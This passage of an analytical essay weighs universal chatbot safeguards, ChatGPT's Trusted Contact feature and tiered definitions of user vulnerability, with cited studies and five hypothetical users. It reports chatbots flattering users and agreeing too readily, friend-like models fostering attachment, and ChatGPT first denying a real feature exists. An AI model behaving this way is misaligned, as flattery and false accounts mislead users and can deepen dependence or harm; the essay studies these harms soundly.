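| Risk to the other 990,000 users | Cases in the high-risk group | Cases among everyone else | Prevented by helping the high-risk group | Prevented by changing the chatbot for everyone |
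|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 100 | 495 | 50 | 60 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 11 |

In the first row, the universal change prevents more cases even though the other policy identifies every high-risk user, which no real classifier would do. In the second row, nearly all the harm falls on the high-risk group, and a classifier that identified only half of that group would still prevent more cases than the universal change.

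Rose's argument also requires a universal measure that works. *A Markov chain model for studying suicide dynamics* found that lowering a small risk across a large healthy population would prevent more suicides than lowering the risk among people with mental illness, but added that this holds in practice only if lowering the healthy population's risk is at least as feasible.

### Which harms are spread widely

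Polek, Neufeld and colleagues (2020), in *How do the prevalence and relative risk of non-suicidal self-injury*, studied two groups of young people in England. Among those who had recently thought about killing themselves, 78% in the larger group and 66% in the other scored below roughly the top 2% for general mental distress. The most distressed young people had by far the highest risk, but a programme for them alone would have missed most of those with suicidal thoughts. The study did not cover deaths or test any universal programme. Suicide deaths among American veterans followed a similar pattern, with about 98% occurring outside the group that the REACH VET model ranked as high risk.

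The harm from sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily, also seems to be widespread. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more balanced one. Those who talked to the sycophantic version were afterwards about 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Adjusting for personality, age and attitudes to AI hardly changed these effects, and the researchers concluded that anyone could be susceptible. However, the quarrels were fairly minor, and the study measured people's intentions, not their actions.

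Other harms look more concentrated among certain users. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, the chatbots' replies became concerning faster with simulated users who had mania or psychosis than with the others. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) says that in two studies by OpenAI and MIT, the most isolated participants accounted for the link between heavy chatbot use and outcomes such as loneliness and dependence. If so, slightly reducing every user's risk would prevent few cases.

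Even then, a universal safeguard may be worth having if it has few drawbacks, because companies cannot reliably identify the people at high risk. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model for everyone in October 2025 and reported 65% to 80% fewer undesirable replies in sensitive conversations. Users did not have to be labelled vulnerable to benefit, but the model still had to detect distress in the conversation, so this kind of safeguard can miss the same people as a classifier. Preventing a chatbot from flattering any user avoids this problem because it does not depend on detection.

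### What adults would lose

Sam Altman made the main objection to universal limits in October 2025, when he wrote that OpenAI's mental-health precautions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems", according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*. He said the company could now relax most of the precautions. He also promised erotica for verified adults, on the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, but OpenAI later postponed it.

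By contrast, the technology columnist Mike Elgan argues in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026) that adults should have the same protection as users of ChatGPT for Teens, which blocks romantic conversations and is not allowed to suggest that it is conscious or has feelings for the user. He argues that adults would lose no useful information, and that OpenAI withholds the protection because attachment is profitable.

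There is good evidence for part of his argument. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,028 UK adults were randomly assigned versions of a language model altered to behave more or less like a friend. They talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On scales from 0 to 100, people with the friendlier versions found them 7 points more engaging and felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended. They did not find the friendlier versions detectably more helpful, and a month of use brought no clear benefit to their mental or social health.

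A company could therefore make its chatbot less like a friend without making it much less useful to most people. The change would still take away something people enjoy, although the friendlier versions' lead in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Attachment was strongest with the moderately friendly versions, so banning only extreme behaviour would not solve the problem. The participants had not chosen the model as a companion, and someone who relies on one every night might lose much more.

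Elgan's argument is weaker for the teen version's other limits, on graphic content and discussion of self-harm, because the novelist needs some of that material. A company could stop its chatbot from claiming to have feelings to any user, including adults, without restricting what adults can write about.

Users' preferences, as well as profit, may be an obstacle to universal limits. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use that chatbot again, so users might resent losing such replies. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* discusses what Rose called the prevention paradox, in which a measure that greatly benefits a population offers little to each person in it. In the first row of the table, about 17,000 users would have to accept the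 change for each case it prevented. That is easy to justify if they lose some flattery, but harder if they lose answers they need. The paradox may also be one reason lawmakers have found it easier to restrict chatbots for teenagers than for everyone.

### How Trusted Contact works

With self-identification, people who want more protection ask for it and everyone else is left alone. Trusted Contact, which ChatGPT has offered adults since May 2026, is an example. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* and the company's launch announcement describe these steps:

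1. The user opens ChatGPT's settings and names one adult, giving an email address and, if they like, a phone number.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline or don't answer, the user can choose someone else.
3. Automated monitoring looks for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. If it finds any, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to begin.
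5. Trained reviewers assess the situation.
6. If they also see a serious concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message that mentions only that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks them to check in.

The warning in step 4 is an important protection. OpenAI says that if a user receives no warning, reviewers will not see the conversation and the contact will not be alerted. Users can remove their contact at any time, so someone who did not want the alert could presumably try to stop it while reviewers were deciding.

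OpenAI's sample message tells the contact that the system may have misunderstood and that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe. Being the contact is still worrying, and OpenAI has to hold the contact's details even if they don't use ChatGPT.

### NPR's search for the feature

In September 2026, NPR reported that its reporter, her editor and several other ChatGPT users they asked had never received a notice about Trusted Contact. A producer who had never used ChatGPT then created an account, and nothing during sign-up mentioned the feature. When she asked the chatbot about it by voice, it first said it could not see such a feature and suggested she might be thinking of another app. It corrected itself only after the reporter insisted that ChatGPT had the feature.

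This was an informal test with a handful of people, but it showed a real problem, since nobody can enrol in something they have not heard of. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice conversations, and that in typed ones ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who seems suicidal. Someone in that state could find it harder to set up. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found the steps simple, but thought she might have struggled if she had been very upset. The contact also has to accept before the feature works, which could take days.

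The only public information on uptake is OpenAI's remark about "good adoption". ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If 1% of them enrolled, a company could fairly call those 9 million people good adoption, even though 99% of users would have no contact.

### Who would enrol

People who have been through a crisis and have somebody to turn to seem most likely to enrol. In focus groups held by Whiteside's organisation, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt liked the idea of choosing a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

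Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be more reluctant to use Trusted Contact. Many believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. In the survey of 202 adults, the most common reason for turning to AI was to avoid burdening or worrying someone. To use Trusted Contact, these people would have to do what they were avoiding. People with nobody to name cannot use it. Rose noticed a similar problem with health screening, which tends to attract people at lower risk.

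Low enrolment would limit the feature even if the software were very good. Suppose that 1,000 users are in danger, 10% of them have named a contact, 80% of those contacts have accepted, and the monitoring and reviewers together recognise 75% of the cases. Only 60 contacts would get a message. If OpenAI asked everyone at sign-up and 40% of the people in danger had named someone, 240 contacts would get one. Perfect detection with the original 10% would raise the number only to 80, so making the feature easier to find could do more good than improving the classifier.

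### A tiered definition

Both approaches still treat vulnerability as a single category or avoid defining it. McBain and colleagues studied public ChatGPT conversations and found that the broad definition matched 23 times as many conversations as the narrow one. They recommend reporting three tiers separately. The examples in the table are invented.

| Tier | Example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
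| Crisis or high risk | Someone writes that they intend to end their life | Reliable detection and a way to bring in more help |
| Clinically framed help-seeking | Someone asks whether their panic attacks need treatment | Checks that the advice is accurate and clinically appropriate, and that the chatbot refers people when it should |
| Broad emotional or interpersonal use | Someone talks about a breakup every night | Attention to emotional dependence and to whether the replies suit the user's age |

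This scheme would let a company count a breakup without treating it as an emergency. A regulator could also ask for evidence suited to each tier. Sensitivity matters most for crises, while a test of medical accuracy would be little help in judging whether someone was becoming dependent on the chatbot.

McBain and colleagues proposed the tiers for monitoring and auditing large numbers of conversations, not for deciding how to treat a particular user. They did not test whether using the tiers would improve anyone's health or how accurately software could assign conversations to them. A company that used the tiers to choose interventions would need to test that use separately.

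The middle tier could be the hardest to apply fairly, because it depends partly on how people express themselves. Someone who asks about "depressive symptoms" would fit it easily, but someone who writes that nothing is fun any more might end up in the broad tier, even though they could be just as ill. People who know the clinical terms would then get better-tested advice than people who don't.

The three approaches fail in different ways.

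| Approach | Who is missed | Who bears the burden | What the company must know about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer behaviour for everyone | People whose harm has another cause | All users, usually slightly | Nothing, unless the safeguard depends on recognising distress |
| Trusted Contact | People who do not enrol, or who enrol but reveal nothing | Those who enrol, and their contacts | Whom to contact, and whether the conversation suggests danger |
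| Tiers | People whose conversations fit no tier or get too low a tier | People whose conversations get too high a tier | What the conversation is about and how serious it is |

### The five users under the three approaches

A universal limit on flattery would help the 16-year-old regardless of the age on his account. A sycophantic chatbot might convince him that the quarrel was entirely his friend's fault, which would make him less likely to apologise. Trusted Contact is for adults, though his false date of birth might let him enrol. His conversations belong in the broad emotional tier, but a chatbot that has him recorded as an adult cannot assess whether its replies suit his age.

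The novelist would lose a lot if a company stopped all users from writing about suicide. If it only stopped the chatbot from flattering her, she would lose nothing important and might get more honest criticism. She has no particular reason to name a contact, and none of the three tiers fits her book unless a classifier mistakes her character's crisis for her own.

A chatbot that does not praise every grand plan could help the adult with bipolar disorder at the start of a manic episode, before anyone has noticed it. They are also in a good position to choose a contact, because they are well now and know that another episode is possible. But Trusted Contact responds to talk of suicide, so it would not send an alert about a manic episode in which they never mentioned suicide. Their lesson plans also do not fit any of the tiers.

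The widower might once have named his wife as the person to alert. He could now name his daughter instead, but he would first have to find the setting, and his remark about putting his affairs in order might not be clear enough to trigger an alert. The remark could belong in the crisis tier or in no tier, depending on what he meant. A chatbot that asked every user a brief question after such a remark could find out what he meant without first deciding whether he was vulnerable.

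Trusted Contact would probably not help the 29-year-old woman. She is hiding her plans, so she is unlikely to enrol, and even if she did, her messages don't mention suicide and wouldn't trigger an alert. They also fit none of the tiers. A universal safeguard, such as an extra sentence in the answer to everyone who asks the same practical questions, could still reach her, but nobody has shown that it would change what she does.
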